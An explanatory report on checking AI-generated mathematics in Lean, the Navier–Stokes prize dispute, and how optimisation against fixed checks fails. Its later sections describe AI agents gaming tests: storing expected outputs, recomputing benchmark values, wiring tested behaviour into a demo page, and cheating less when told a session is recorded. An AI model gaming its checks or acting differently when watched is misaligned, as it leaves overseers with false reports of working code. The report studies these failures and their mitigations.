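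They demonstrate this with school algebra. The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of this based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and returned a valid proof. The theorem was true and the formal proof correct, but the user's argument was still wrong.

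Bastounis and colleagues mainly examine OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. They found two places where the written proof and the Lean code differ. One is a lemma about recovering a function from its derivative in a fixed direction. To control the first m derivatives of the recovered function, the written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of the given function F, while the Lean version uses m + 5, so the Lean estimate is weaker.

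The difference comes from how each proof bounds a sum over frequencies. The paper splits F into waves with frequencies k. Recovering the function can multiply a wave's size by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|ᵐ. Control of m + 4 derivatives of F limits the wave's original size to about |k|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. The product is about |k|⁻³, which has a finite sum over all frequencies in two dimensions. The Lean proof instead sums terms of size |k|⁻⁴, which requires one more derivative. The functions in this lemma have derivatives of every order, so the extra requirement doesn't weaken the final theorem. The paper's argument also works with m + 4 derivatives, so the mismatch is no reason to doubt the written lemma.

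The other difference is in the proof that two solutions with the same force and the same starting flow must be identical. OpenAI needs this because showing that one solution breaks down does not rule out another that stays smooth. At one step, the paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between the two flows. The Lean version also uses how steeply that difference varies in space, and it relies on different inequalities. Both proofs then show that the difference is zero.

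Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. If the formal statement is faithful and Lean has a valid proof, the theorem holds even if the written proof differs from the formal one. Their criticism therefore doesn't affect the result, but it matters for other uses of the paper. A mathematician who borrows the written lemma for a new problem, perhaps one where functions have only a few derivatives, cannot rely on Lean having checked it.

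People can also check the written argument by reading it, and some have started. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, Lei and Ren (2026) complete a two-part account of OpenAI's proof for human readers, and claim no original contribution. On 27 November they followed it with *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, which is self-contained and drops several stages of the original construction. Their work is better evidence about OpenAI's written proof than the Lean code is, because they had to follow the written argument, while the Lean code could use any argument that compiled.

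### How hard faithful translation can be

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem that sounds much more sweeping. Stated informally, it is that faithful automatic translation is harder than any computational problem. The theorem depends on an example in which a textbook's definition might not define anything.

Let p be a polynomial with integer coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ. Let N be the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ, and let r = 1/(N + 1). The textbook then remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, which is true of any number r. But if the equation has a solution for every n, then N does not exist, so r is undefined and the remark does not refer to any number.

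Bastounis and colleagues prove that when k is at least 9, no algorithm can decide for every such polynomial whether N exists, even if it could consult a device that solved the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops). They add further layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition to obtain problems at every higher level of a standard scale of difficulty. A translator that always either translated faithfully or correctly refused would have to solve all of them.

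Asking an AI system to keep trying until Lean accepts something does not help. With p = x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so N does not exist. The obvious Lean code uses a function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. The code therefore sets N to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the remark as proved. Similar default values caused several of the errors in human-written program specifications.

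The theorem implies less about ordinary translation than its informal version suggests. It concerns a translator that must give an answer for every case in an infinite family built to be hard. It doesn't limit how often a translator could succeed on real papers, nor does it limit a translator that may say "I don't know". People have no general method for the hard cases either.

A translator could also get around the example by making the hidden assumption explicit and writing "if N exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1". Lean can prove this for every polynomial, and the textbook's author still has to show that N exists, as mathematicians would normally expect. Bastounis and colleagues would presumably reply that this changes the meaning, since the textbook assumed that N exists. But readers of the explicit version can see what still needs proof without knowing how Lean treats empty sets, which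 they would need to know to understand the version with the default value. The default-value example is therefore the more useful part of the argument for anyone who reviews formal statements.

### The Navier–Stokes problem as written in 2000

In the cases so far, somebody translated a statement badly. With the Navier–Stokes prize problem, nearly everyone agrees on what the official text means and that OpenAI answered it, but they disagree about whether the text states the right problem.

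The equations describe how the velocity u and pressure p of a fluid change over time:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

The number ν is the viscosity, which measures the fluid's internal friction, and f is any external force acting on the fluid. A further equation states that the fluid is incompressible. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts out smooth stays smooth forever, or whether its speed can become infinite after a finite time, which they call blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Charles Fefferman wrote the official description, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, which asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

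| Option | Space | External force | Claim to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Every smooth starting flow has a solution that stays smooth forever |
| B | A box that repeats in every direction | None | The same |
| C | All of three-dimensional space | Any smooth force that fades fast enough | For some starting flow and force, no solution stays smooth forever |
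| D | A box that repeats in every direction | Any smooth force that fades fast enough | The same |

Options A and C could both have been true, since fluids might always stay smooth with no force applied and still break down under some carefully chosen force. The opposite of A is that some starting flow breaks down with no force. C is easier to prove than that, because the solver may choose the force as well as the starting flow. Disproving A also proves C, since the chosen force can be zero, but proving C leaves A open.

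Fefferman offered four options to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". A list of errata has since added a condition that Fefferman had left implicit, that the pressure in the repeating box must also repeat, but options C and D still include the force.

### OpenAI's proof of option C

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced proofs of C and D. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its speed becomes infinite at time 1 although its total energy stays finite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the same day that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result.

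The construction works backwards. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* explains that anyone can choose an incompressible flow and a pressure, calculate how far they are from satisfying the unforced equation, and define the force f as the remainder, so that the equation with f holds automatically. The hard part is finding a flow whose speed becomes infinite while f stays smooth.

OpenAI's flow is a spinning column of fluid that shrinks towards a point. If τ is the time remaining before blow-up, the column's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2−h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. Its speed grows like τ^(−1/2−h). Its volume scales as the radius squared times the height, or τ^(3/2−h). Multiplying this by the speed squared gives an energy of order τ^(1/2−3h), which goes to zero even as the speed goes to infinity.

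This flow alone would need an infinite force in a ring around the column, so OpenAI's system added pulses that oscillate rapidly in space. The pulses' effects on velocity average out around the ring, but the momentum they carry does not, and it cancels the infinite part of the force. The remaining force is smooth.

Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, writes that the AI system in a sense found and exploited a loophole in the question. "Loophole" describes the result better than it describes how OpenAI obtained it. OpenAI chose to try the forced versions of the problem, options C and D, from the start, assigning them to some groups of agents and options A and B to others. The agents reached their proof about 88 hours after the first of them began, and formalising it in Lean took another 17 hours. The idea of using a force was not new either. The mathematicians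 Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent the previous few years developing ways to construct forces that cause blow-up. Martínez-Zoroa told Howlett that most other groups had been studying the case without a force.

### Whether the force can be removed

Ten days after OpenAI's announcement, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) showed in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* that the force matters. The average of OpenAI's flow around the axis grows at different rates in different directions, and the flow is perfectly symmetric about the axis in a shrinking core. The three mathematicians prove that a flow with both features stays smooth if the force is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Zero is a real-analytic force, so such a flow cannot blow up without a force.

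The force in OpenAI's construction must therefore be smooth without being analytic. A standard example is e^(−1/x²), with the value 0 at x = 0. All its derivatives are 0 there, so its power series around that point is 0 everywhere, yet the function is positive at every other point. Similarly, in Lei and Ren's simplified version of OpenAI's construction, the force and all its derivatives are 0 at the point where the flow blows up. Lei and Ren also show that restarting the flow shortly before blow-up and rescaling it can make the force arbitrarily weak everywhere. But Constantin and colleagues' theorem rules out setting the force to zero.

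The theorem applies only to flows with both features, so it does not rule out unforced blow-up by another route. Howlett fairly reports it as proof that OpenAI's method could not solve the full problem without a completely new idea. Howlett also says the force is unlike anything in the real world, but this goes beyond what Constantin and colleagues proved, since being non-analytic does not make a force physically impossible.

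Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago thought the theorem confirmed that OpenAI had settled the prize problem but not the main problem about the equations. He told Howlett that the version with a force had turned out to be "different from the problem we really wanted to solve". Córdoba disagreed that the force was unnatural, arguing that it makes sense to include one because every fluid we know of is subject to some external force.

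Córdoba is right that real fluids are subject to forces, but gravity, the most familiar one and Fefferman's example, could not set OpenAI's fluid moving. Gravity is conservative, meaning that it is the gradient of some function φ. In an incompressible fluid that fills all of space, as in options A and C, one can absorb φ into the pressure and remove gravity from the equation. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) gives a short proof that a fluid starting from rest stays at rest under any conservative force, so OpenAI's fluid needs a non-conservative force to start moving.

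Stirring alone is also not enough to get past the obstacle. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric Navier-Stokes flows* (Ingimarson, Kukavica and Xu, 2026) replaces the requirement that the force be analytic with a requirement on its curl, which measures how the force makes the fluid rotate. If the curl looks the same from every angle around the axis, a flow with OpenAI's two features still stays smooth.

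The force is one of many that cause blow-up, though. *Density of Forces* shows how to produce others by slightly altering OpenAI's flow away from the point of blow-up and adjusting the force to match. This does not mean that blow-up would survive a small disturbance if the force stayed the same, as one might want from a physical effect. Córdoba's argument therefore justifies having f in the equation, but it doesn't make this particular f natural.

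### Blow-up without a force

Between September and November, mathematicians could not rule out that fluids blow up only when an external force acts on them. Then, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof that blow-up can happen without any such force. They made heavy use of AI to produce the proof and released a Lean formalisation with it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the strategy as one that experts had thought might work. Alpöge and Buckmaster first compute an approximate solution that repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales, and then prove that an exact solution lies close to it.

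Tao considers the strategy broadly clear but writes that the paper needs more work before it is a proper, professionally written proof. Faisal (2026) reported on 21 November in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that the key numerical calculation behind the 79-page paper had not been released.

This result shows that smooth flows can break down on their own, which answers the question Silvestre had called the main one. It also proves option C a second time, with f equal to zero. Anyone who only wanted to know whether blow-up was possible would have been right to believe so in September, but the first proof of option C left it uncertain what an undisturbed fluid can do.

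### Acceptance as well as correctness

A correct proof of one of the four options is not enough to win the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, dated September 2018, requires a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, normally a refereed one, and then withstand at least two years of examination. The solution must also win general acceptance among mathematicians, which the institute may judge from independent articles, conferences and awards. If the institute then decides to review the solution in detail, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

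These requirements protect mainly against wrong or poorly understood proofs. They do not test whether the official question was the best one. A solution has to answer the question as officially described, not a closely related one. For most of the seven problems, the rules provide for an unsatisfying counterexample. If it shows that the original problem survives rewording or the removal of a special case, the institute may award a small separate prize and keep the main one. As things stood in September, this described option C rather well, but the provision does not cover Navier–Stokes or P versus NP. For those two problems, the rules treat an answer in either direction as a normal solution.

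In its statements, the institute puts more weight on understanding than on the verdict. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's, says that the problem has "apparently been settled", that the institute's process is deliberately unhurried, and that it hopes mathematicians will gain new understanding from studying the proof. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) responds to Alpöge's formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Tao describes as enormous and existing only in Lean. The institute acknowledges that formal verification was much less developed when it devised the rules, but it stands by their principles of correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

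A Lean proof can establish correctness very quickly, as it did in 17 hours for Navier–Stokes. Whether mathematicians understand the proof depends on work like Lei and Ren's, for which the rules allow years.

### Whether there was a single intent

Silvestre and Córdoba disagreed about the 2000 text, though neither had misread it. If intent means what Silvestre and most of the other researchers wanted, the text was too weak, because a proof of C satisfied it but left their question open. By Córdoba's standard the text was fine, because a force belongs in the problem.

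The institute's own descriptions also differ on the problem's purpose. An early version of its public page, *Navier-Stokes Equations*, describes the challenge as making substantial progress toward a mathematical theory of the equations. An informal summary in a Clay Mathematics Institute report describes it as showing that the equations have a unique solution, and refers readers to the official statement for details. Taken literally, that summary would exclude every proof of blow-up, with or without a force.

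Fefferman's document gives evidence both for and against the view that he meant to allow a force. Shortly after listing the options, he writes that either A and B hold or some smooth starting flow blows up in finite time, which seems to be about fluids without a force. But the equation on the first page includes a force, and options C and D explicitly allow one. He does not explain why they do, beyond a general wish to give solvers some leeway. The force is therefore unlike the reversed sign or the forgotten zero, which the author would agree at once was a mistake.

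More plausibly, several intents fitted the same text, and for 26 years nobody needed to choose between them. A proof of A or an example of blow-up without a force would have satisfied everyone. Only a proof of C that left A open could divide the people who cared about the equations in general from those who cared about fluids with no external force. Even when OpenAI published such a proof, nobody knew at first whether the difference mattered, since the force it used might have been easy to remove. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol needed a new theorem to show that the force was not easy to remove for this kind of flow.

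## What happens when a system is optimised against a fixed check

### A store that recomputed its values

A key-value store is a simple database in which a client saves a value under a key and can retrieve it later. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write such stores from scratch. Their system, Jitskit, works in rounds. The agents propose a design and write the code, tests check that a read returns whatever the client last wrote, and a benchmark measures how many operations the store completes per second. The results guide the next round.

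On one workload, speed did not improve for about 12 rounds, then rose roughly sixfold. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handles reads. The benchmark used a fixed rule to compute each value from its key and a small seed. The store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and used the same rule to recompute the value whenever a client requested it. Every answer was right, so the store passed the correctness tests.

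The speed came from saving memory. In an example specification from Liu and colleagues, the store must hold 250 million 100-byte values using at most 8 gigabytes of memory. The values take up 25 gigabytes, so most of them have to go on disk, which is slow. The same number of seeds takes up 4 gigabytes, which is within the limit. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, reports a conference talk in which Ion Stoica, one of the researchers, described the store as no longer saving data. It did save the seeds, but it would have lost any data that didn't follow the benchmark's rule.

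### Requirement gap and model gap

The same Berkeley group uses this store to separate two faults that a check can have. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, define the requirement gap as the difference between what the people responsible want and what they have written down. Nobody had written that the store must keep whatever values clients supply, and the researchers admit that they hadn't thought to. The model gap is the difference between the real world and the environment assumptions behind the check. The benchmark's values were predictable, and real clients' values need not be. ("Model" here means a description of the surroundings, not an AI model.)

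Krentsel and colleagues also name an evaluation gap, which occurs when a check accepts a program that violates the written specification, for instance because the tests miss a case. A sound proof closes this gap but not the other two.

The requirement gap and the model gap need separate repairs. Adding only a requirement that the store keep any value it receives would not have changed the verdict, because tests with predictable values cannot distinguish a stored value from a recomputed one. Testing with unpredictable values would have exposed this particular program, but the specification might still have left out another requirement, such as that values must survive a crash.

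It can be hard to tell which gap caused a failure. The example specification from Liu and colleagues states that a read returns the last value written. If that sentence covers all possible values, it rules out the recomputing store, and only the benchmark was at fault. Another of Krentsel and colleagues' examples is clearer. An optimiser had to balance the load in an AI model that sends each input to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. It improved its score by sending some experts no traffic. The written objective did not require every expert to receive work, and the failure did not depend on a false assumption about the surroundings.

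### Why a search finds the gap

Programmers could use a benchmark with predictable values for years without harm, because anyone who knows what a database is for would reject one that doesn't keep its data. Krentsel and colleagues point out that human developers use experience and common sense to fill in missing requirements, which AI agents do less reliably. The number of attempts also matters. Suppose one candidate program in a thousand exploits a gap in the check and outscores every genuine solution. Someone who writes a single program will almost never find the gap, but a search that tries 2,000 independent candidates and keeps the best will end with an exploit about 86% of the time (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86).

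Real searches need fewer attempts than this because each failed test and benchmark score gives the agent more information about what the check rewards, and the agent uses it to produce the next candidate. The same check is then used to guide the search and to evaluate its result.

A search that optimises against a fixed check can discard a genuine solution. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents one set of tests and kept another hidden. In one run, an agent wrote a real C compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another candidate in the same run contained no compiler, only stored outputs for the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected it because it had the higher visible score.

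Krentsel and colleagues reserve the term "reward hacking" for cases like this, in which the search selects a program *because* the unwanted behaviour raises its score. A rare timing fault that the tests happen to miss is an ordinary bug. If an agent removes the program's locks to make it faster, and the search selects the faster version even though it now has the same fault, that is reward hacking. Neither case requires an intention to deceive.

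### What an incomplete proxy costs

A small example shows how optimising a proxy can first help and then harm. Suppose somebody values two things, x and y, at √x + √y, so more of either is better but each extra unit adds less. x and y share a budget, x + y ≤ 10, and neither can be negative. An optimiser receives a proxy that counts only x, and it starts at (3, 3) with 4 units of the budget unused.

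| Point (x, y) | Proxy score, x | Value, √x + √y |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3.46 |
| (7, 3) | 7 | 4.38 |
| (9, 1) | 9 | 4.00 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 3.16 |

The optimiser first uses the spare budget to increase x without reducing y, so the value rises. From (7, 3) onwards it can increase x only by reducing y, and the value falls while the proxy keeps rising. The value stays above its starting level until y has dropped to about 0.1. Someone who checked at (9, 1) would see an improvement on the start and might let the optimiser continue.

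Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and a person's value U rises with each one. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and raising any attribute brings the state closer to that limit. The proxy rises with each attribute it counts, but it counts fewer than L. The optimiser moves step by step through possible states and eventually maximises the proxy.

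Their main theorem concerns the set of possible states whose value is at least u. If this set is closed and bounded for every u, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, then optimising any such proxy eventually brings the value down to u or lower, however low u is. The guarantee fails if the set is not closed and bounded for every u. Requiring the set to be closed and bounded roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

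The proof starts from a state with the highest proxy score among the possible states with value at least u. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly frees room to raise one that the proxy counts, which makes the proxy score higher than in any state with value at least u. An optimiser that maximises the proxy must therefore end up in a state with value below u.

The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. If the person in the example valued x + y instead of √x + √y, each unit moved from y to x would add exactly as much value as it removed. The optimiser would finish at (10, 0), the value would rise from 6 to 10, and the incomplete proxy would do no harm.

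For the loss to be large, the omitted attribute must also be able to fall a long way. In the square-root example, y cannot fall below 0, so the loss is limited, and an optimiser that started from (1, 1) would raise the value from 2 to 3.16. The loss has no limit if y can keep falling below 0, as a bank balance can, and the value is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), which also rises ever more slowly as x and y increase. This value starts at about −0.1. If y can fall to −5, the optimiser ends at (15, −5) with a value of about −148, and if y can fall to −10, the value ends near −22,000.

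The theorem describes where optimisation ends but not how soon the harm begins. The early gain in the table depends on a separate assumption, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call efficiency, that the optimiser takes from y only when increasing x requires the budget. Without this assumption, an optimiser might destroy a lot of y for a tiny gain in x, and the only way to guarantee no loss would be to switch the optimiser off immediately.

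The paper also considers two remedies. The first is to require the optimiser to leave the omitted attributes as they are, so that it stops at (7, 3) and keeps the gain. However, a designer who forgot an attribute can hardly tell the optimiser to protect it. The second is to change the proxy as the optimiser runs. At (7, 3), a little extra budget adds value at a rate of 0.29 per unit if spent on y, but only 0.19 if spent on x. A proxy that counts only y would therefore move the optimiser back towards (5, 5), where value peaks at 4.47. Somebody has to intervene again at that point, or the optimiser will continue to (0, 10).

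Even a proxy that omits nothing can cause great harm through a small error. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025)

 paper on proxy rewards, gives an example. A system can earn a large reward M by reaching a final goal, but each visit to the goal commits it to a very long wait before it can earn anything more. The proxy differs from the true reward in one respect: it also pays M/20 at an intermediate step. A system that stays at that step forever collects M/20 every time, which averages out higher than M followed by a long wait, so it never reaches the goal.

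### Four Goodhart effects

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind this, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018:

- Regressional: the proxy matches the goal imperfectly, so choosing the highest scorers partly means choosing the largest mismatches, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone.
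- Extremal: optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range in which it tracked the goal.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together without the proxy producing the goal, so raising one does not raise the other.
- Adversarial: a person or system with a different aim manipulates the proxy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length to illustrate the causal kind. If informative answers tend to be longer and better, a grader may learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

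*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether too much optimisation is useless or harmful depends on how often very large mismatches occur between the measure and the goal. If the distribution of mismatches has a long tail, optimising the measure is more likely to damage the goal. The recomputing store looks like a mismatch from such a tail, because few programs behave like it, but those that do score extremely well and are almost useless as databases.

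### Coding agents and impossible tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents pass a check by violating the stated requirement. It alters the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written description. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong answer, and in the "conflicting" version, two tests require incompatible results. Agents were told to put the description first, so any agent that passes has not followed that instruction.

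GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks built from SWE-bench. On one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, it passed only 2.9%. These rates do not show how often agents violate requirements in ordinary work, where they can usually pass legitimately.

More recent models still do this on the short problems. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, against 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. All of Sonnet's passes were on one-off tasks, which made up half of all tasks. The smallest model had the lowest rate, but the rate did not simply rise or fall with capability. Ghosh's agents had different tools and fewer attempts than those in the main LiveCodeBench runs by Zhong and colleagues, so comparing the two studies does not show a trend.

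### Correct tests that leave something out

An agent can also neglect the request even when every test is correct. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table in another programming framework and deliver it as a library that other programmers could reuse. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run 222 tests of the table's behaviour and see the tests' names and results, but not their code. In the other 6, they had no access to the tests.

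Without the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. With them, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. But in seven of those 11, the agent had put some of the tested behaviour directly into a demonstration page, and the matching part of the library was missing or unused. This happened in two of Claude's six runs and five of GPT-5.5's. The remaining GPT-5.5 run never used the tests and produced a real library that scored 161.

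Ma and colleagues confirmed the finding by disabling parts of the libraries. After they disabled the code for resizing columns, all 29 resizing tests still passed in one GPT-5.5 run, while 12 of the 29 failed in a Claude run that had earned the same total score.

The paper does not call this reward hacking, because the tests were sound and a proper library would pass all of them. It counts as reward hacking in this report because the agents scored well by means that the test writers did not want. The tests operated the table through a demonstration page and could not detect where the code was, so they were too weak as a specification of a reusable library.

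*The Check Becomes the Spec*, a blog post about this experiment, overstates the result when it concludes that any check an agent can see becomes its specification. In four of the high-scoring runs, Claude delivered a library that worked. The tests still affected those runs, since Claude wrote no test files of its own when it had access to the tests, compared with 10 or 11 in each run without access. The experiment covers a single task, with three runs of each agent per condition, so it shows that the effect occurs but provides little evidence of how common it is.

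SpecBench has 30 tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests exercise one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features without adding requirements. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden tests, because its features did not work together.

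The gap between the two pass rates was smaller for stronger models, and longer searches did not reliably remove it. The gap also grew with task size. Its 90th percentile, the level that one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although size only weakly predicted the gap for any single task.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of reward hacking, which probably overstates how much reward hacking occurred. They found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that did not work together or from unusual cases. An agent that tries to build a database and fails has not necessarily exploited the tests. The gap is better evidence of how far visible tests can overstate a program's quality.

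### What lowered the rates

Small changes to the instructions had large effects on the impossible tasks:

| Change | Model and tasks | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instruction to stop and explain flawed tests | GPT-5, conflicting LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
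| The same option | o3, conflicting SWE-bench | 49% | 12% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Notice that an AI reviewer will read the transcript | Sonnet 5.5, one-off LiveCodeBench | 22 of 60 | 8 of 60 | Ghosh |
| Notice that a person will review the work | The same | 22 of 60 | 6 of 60 | Ghosh |
| "This session is recorded." | The same | 22 of 60 | 6 of 60 | Ghosh |
| Instruction not to write special cases for tests | The same | 22 of 60 | 1 of 60 | Ghosh |

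Part of the 92% may reflect an unclear request, because the loosest prompt that Zhong and colleagues tried told the agent both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. In Ghosh's study, Sonnet passed as many of the unaltered tasks with the extra sentence as without it, so the lower rates did not come with worse performance on ordinary work.

These measures worked better for some models than for others. The strict instruction left o3 at 33%, and the option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on the OpenAI models. Ma and colleagues tried a prompt that described the tests as a development aid rather than the goal. With this prompt, none of Claude's three runs bypassed the library, compared with two of three under a looser prompt. GPT-5.5 bypassed it in two of three runs with this prompt and in all three with the looser one.

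Restricting access to the tests constrains agents whether or not they follow instructions. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Read-only access to the tests preserved more of the agents' performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but they could still fit their code to the tests.

### When better tests close the gap

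For some tasks, a better check is enough to prevent these failures. Krentsel and colleagues describe a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and must output (x + y) mod 256. There are only 65,536 pairs of inputs, so a test can cover every one, and nothing else about the output matters. This closes both gaps, but only for the correctness of the output. Speed, power use and heat tolerance would each need their own requirements and assumptions.

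An added check can also stop a particular exploit in a more open task. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent trained with the benchmark's automatic grader learned to produce output that misled the grader. After one general check on the style of the output was added, the problem did not return in follow-up experiments.

Results across several tasks are more mixed. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the hidden set unchanged. The gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 for an SQL database, rose by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely moved for several other tasks. They conclude that extra tests help when an agent can build what the tests describe but had no signal to do so before. When the combined features are hard to build, the extra tests can make things worse, because the agent struggles to satisfy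 conflicting demands on closely connected code.

Repairs can also uncover further exploits. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a procedure in which one AI agent looks for ways to pass a check without doing the task, and a second repairs the check. Each repair blocks one exploit and forces the first agent to find new ones. A third agent confirms that a legitimate solution still passes, since a repair can easily make the check too strict. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) includes a similar safeguard.

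Liu and colleagues had the same experience with their stores. On a workload recorded from a real service, the keys were closely packed whole numbers, and an agent used them directly as positions in memory. The store was fast, but it would have returned wrong data for most other kinds of key. The researchers fixed this by scrambling the keys in a way the agent could not predict. They add that if clients really will use only closely packed whole numbers, the design is a legitimate optimisation rather than an exploit, and that restriction should be written into the specification.

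Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem suggests that partial repairs will not be enough under unlimited optimisation. It applies to every proxy that omits at least one attribute, so a proxy that counts nine attributes out of ten can still lead to the same kind of loss as one that counts two. Real searches eventually stop, however, so a repair is worthwhile if it makes the remaining exploits harder to find than a genuine solution.

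Developers now design benchmarks to make their checks harder to exploit. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) attacked its own checkers during development, turned each successful attack into a new check, and tested the new checks on correct solutions too. Some of its tasks use public tests, whose answers an agent could memorise, so it also grades on altered versions with answers the agent has never seen.

Keeping tests secret does not make up for a missing requirement. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes withholding tests from the agent that writes the code, but relies on human approval to catch errors in the requirements and on evidence from the running system to catch errors in the assumptions about its environment. People who forget a requirement are likely to leave it out of their hidden tests too. If Liu and colleagues had withheld a second set of tests with values generated by the same rule,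 the recomputing store would have passed those as well.

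## When the surroundings change and the specification does not

A frozen specification can stop protecting people even when nobody optimises against it. In the formula W, S ⊢ R, the requirement R depends on both the environment assumptions W and the specification S. If an assumption is false, R may still hold by luck, so the error can go unnoticed for years.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up 39 seconds after its main engine's ignition sequence began. Its two inertial reference units, which calculate the rocket's orientation and movement, had shut down. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the official inquiry, traces the loss to software that engineers had carried over almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

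The faulty code aligned the units before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for 50 seconds after the units switched to flight mode, so that a crew could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. Crews had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

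One of the numbers in this code, the horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. As btw.media describes, the software converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion might fail, and they protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed these three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were right about Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large for the integer.

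The specification required each unit to report any such error, store the details and shut down the processor. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit, which ran the same software, followed about 0.05 seconds later. The rocket's main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

The engineers assumed that horizontal bias would stay within a limit, and this became false when the software moved to a new rocket. Lions found that even for Ariane 4, nobody had fully analysed what values the variable could take after lift-off, so the assumption had been correct for that rocket but lacked good evidence.

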